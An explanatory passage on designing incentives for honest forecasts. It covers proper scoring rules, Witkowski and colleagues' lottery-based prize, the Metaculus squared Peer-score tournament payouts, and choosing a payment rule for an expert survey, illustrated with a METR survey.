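Collecting forecasts during a tournament adds another incentive to gamble. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), on a match-prediction tournament, notes that forecasters in second or third place near the end would make bolder forecasts to catch up. It recommends collecting every forecast before the first match. This prevents late gambles but not the kind of planning Landgraf did, which requires no match results.

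### A lottery that makes a prize honest

Prizes still have practical advantages. Witkowski and colleagues note that Netflix's million-dollar prize for better predictions of film ratings drew attention that small payments to everyone would not have, and that a single prize requires only one transfer of money. But they also prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can give a strict incentive for honesty. Such a contest has only as many possible results as contestants, while each contestant has infinitely many possible reports, so some false report must do as well as the true one.

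Their remedy is to draw the winner by lottery. Let *R* be a proper score between 0 and 1. With *n* forecasters, forecaster *i* wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*R* of forecaster *i* − average *R* of the others).

Every forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, and the score shifts it up or down. The chances are never negative and always add up to one. Because forecasters can't change each other's scores, they do best by maximizing the average of *R*, which an honest report does. The simpler rule of dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would lead forecasters to shade their reports, because that sum changes with the outcome.

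In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, and the quadratic rule as *R*, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time by saying 80% and 48.5% by claiming certainty. The lottery therefore rewards honesty, but it barely favors the better forecaster, and with *n* contestants nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*. For a contest with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery on each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

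The lottery also works for means and medians, again with a score between 0 and 1, so it still needs a known range when the target is a mean. Suppose METR had capped *S* at 5 and offered its 88 experts one prize of $4,400. Overstating the mean by half a unit would have cost an expert 50 cents on average, the same as under the flat quadratic rule paying up to $50 each, but METR would have made one payment instead of 88.

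### Metaculus and the squared total

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, divides tournament prize money among forecasters instead of using a single winner or a lottery. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, each forecast earns a Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. The site adds up each forecaster's Peer scores over the tournament and replaces negative totals with zero. A forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of the resulting total.

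In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain announced the formula for Metaculus in 2024. In his example, five forecasters compete for $1,000. Those with total scores of 1,200, 600 and 300 win $762, $190 and $48, and those with −600 and −1,500 win nothing. Users had complained that the previous formula was too complicated, and it had sometimes given one person more than 90% of the prize money.

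*New Tournament Scoring*, a companion post by Sylvain, explains the choice. Prizes proportional to the totals would have spread the money too thinly. In past tournaments, squaring the Peer total would have given the best forecaster 21% of the money on average and the top ten 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the old formula. Another advantage is that an easy question, on which everybody says 99.9%, leaves the prizes unchanged. Sylvain concedes that setting negative totals to zero is arbitrary, but some such step is necessary because squaring alone would have made −1,500 the winning total in the example.

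Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. The number needed depends on the forecaster's edge. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of 30 independent events has an 80% chance, while everyone else says 50%. Honest reports would earn a Peer score of about 19 per question, close to what Sylvain assumes for a good forecaster. If the forecaster takes the rest of the prize pool as fixed and expects a small share of it, the best report is about 85%, which raises the average prize by about 4% compared with honest reporting. With 300 questions, the best report falls to about 80.4%.

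Most of this distortion comes from squaring the total. More extreme forecasts make the total more variable, and squaring rewards a high total more than it penalizes a low one. If Metaculus kept the floor but made prizes proportional to positive totals, the best report with 30 questions would be about 80.5%. If all 30 questions depended on the same event, the forecaster would do best to report near certainty, though Metaculus does reduce the weight of questions it finds highly correlated.

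The current rules contain another step, a minimum prize of $50 for tournaments that ended after 1 June 2025, up from $10. Money from smaller prizes goes to forecasters with higher scores. The rule saves the cost of sending out many small sums, but it now gives someone on course for a $40 prize a reason to take chances.

Timing also distorts forecasts on Metaculus. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that predictions there are substantially too high when the event could happen early, since a forecaster who bets on an early event can only be proved right in the short term. Metaculus already tries to remove this incentive by counting a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date. According to the study, there is little practical room to align the incentives more closely.

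### Choosing a rule for a survey

| Scheme | What it draws out | Reward for research | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Whatever the question asks for | None | Careless answers, or shading by people with a stake |
| Cut-off payment, fixed distance | Midpoint of the likeliest interval | Strong | Wrong for the mean if beliefs are skewed |
| Cut-off payment, fixed factor | Median, if beliefs are symmetric on a log scale | Strong | Can't give the mean |
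| Quadratic rule over a known range | Mean | Weak | Costs nearly the maximum for everyone |
| Prize for the best | Depends on the rivals | Strong, but some of the effort goes into tactics | Extreme or hedged forecasts |
| Lottery weighted by a proper score | Mean or median, depending on the score | Weak | The best forecaster may lose |

A simpler rule can be the better choice because many forecasters never work out which report pays best, and in some experiments showing people the incentives made their answers worse. Under rules that reward honest reports and never charge anyone, a misreport loses only pennies, so a researcher may spend five minutes of a ten-minute survey explaining an incentive too small to notice. Larger payments don't solve this. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, find that raising the payments of a proper rule biases the reports of risk-averse people.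 A cut-off payment takes one sentence to explain, and it rewards careful work better than the alternatives when beliefs are symmetric.

One argument for a proper rule is that researchers can truthfully tell people that an honest answer pays best on average, and can read the answers as means or medians without guessing at each person's private uncertainty. Under an improper rule, most respondents may ignore the formula, but a few who study it can shift the average of a small expert panel. Contest winners have shown that capable people work out which answer pays best when the prize is large enough.

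The first consideration is the number of questions, because luck and distortions both average out over many independent questions. With 40 or more, a researcher can pay by the quadratic rule and apply a floor only to the total, with almost no loss of honesty. When the aim is to motivate effort, Li and colleagues suggest another way to use several questions. Suppose a survey has ten yes-or-no questions that look like coin flips at first, and research has a one in ten chance of settling each one. If every correct answer pays $5, research raises the forecaster's expected payment by $2.50. If the forecaster can instead stake the whole $50 on one question chosen after the research, the increase is about $16. The drawback is that the forecaster then has no reason to take care over the other nine answers.

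When there is only one question, the choice of rule depends most on how skewed the outcome is. If a surprise is about as likely to be high as low, as with next month's temperature, a payment cut off at zero elicits the mean at low cost. If surprises fall mostly on one side and the researcher needs a mean, the options are the flat quadratic rule with a capped outcome and a flat fee with a clear question. The quadratic rule is better for people with a stake in the answer, and the fee is better for specialists who have little time and a reputation to protect.

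When the budget is tight, the researcher can pay a few randomly chosen respondents adequately, or hold a lottery in which better scores raise the chance of winning. If the scoring rule rewards honest reporting, the lottery also ensures that honest reporting remains the best strategy for people who dislike risk.

METR's survey asked busy professionals one question about a skewed ratio, on a budget of a few thousand dollars. It could have asked each expert for the median of *S*, the value that *S* was equally likely to be above or below, and offered $50 to anyone within a factor of 1.5 of the result. About a quarter of the machine-learning experts and fewer than a quarter of the economists would have won. The offer takes one line to explain, never requires experts to pay, and works the same whichever way up the ratio is written. But it elicits the median only from experts whose uncertainty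 is symmetric on a log scale. An expert who saw a small chance that AI would make the work several times slower would have had a reason to leave that possibility out of the forecast.
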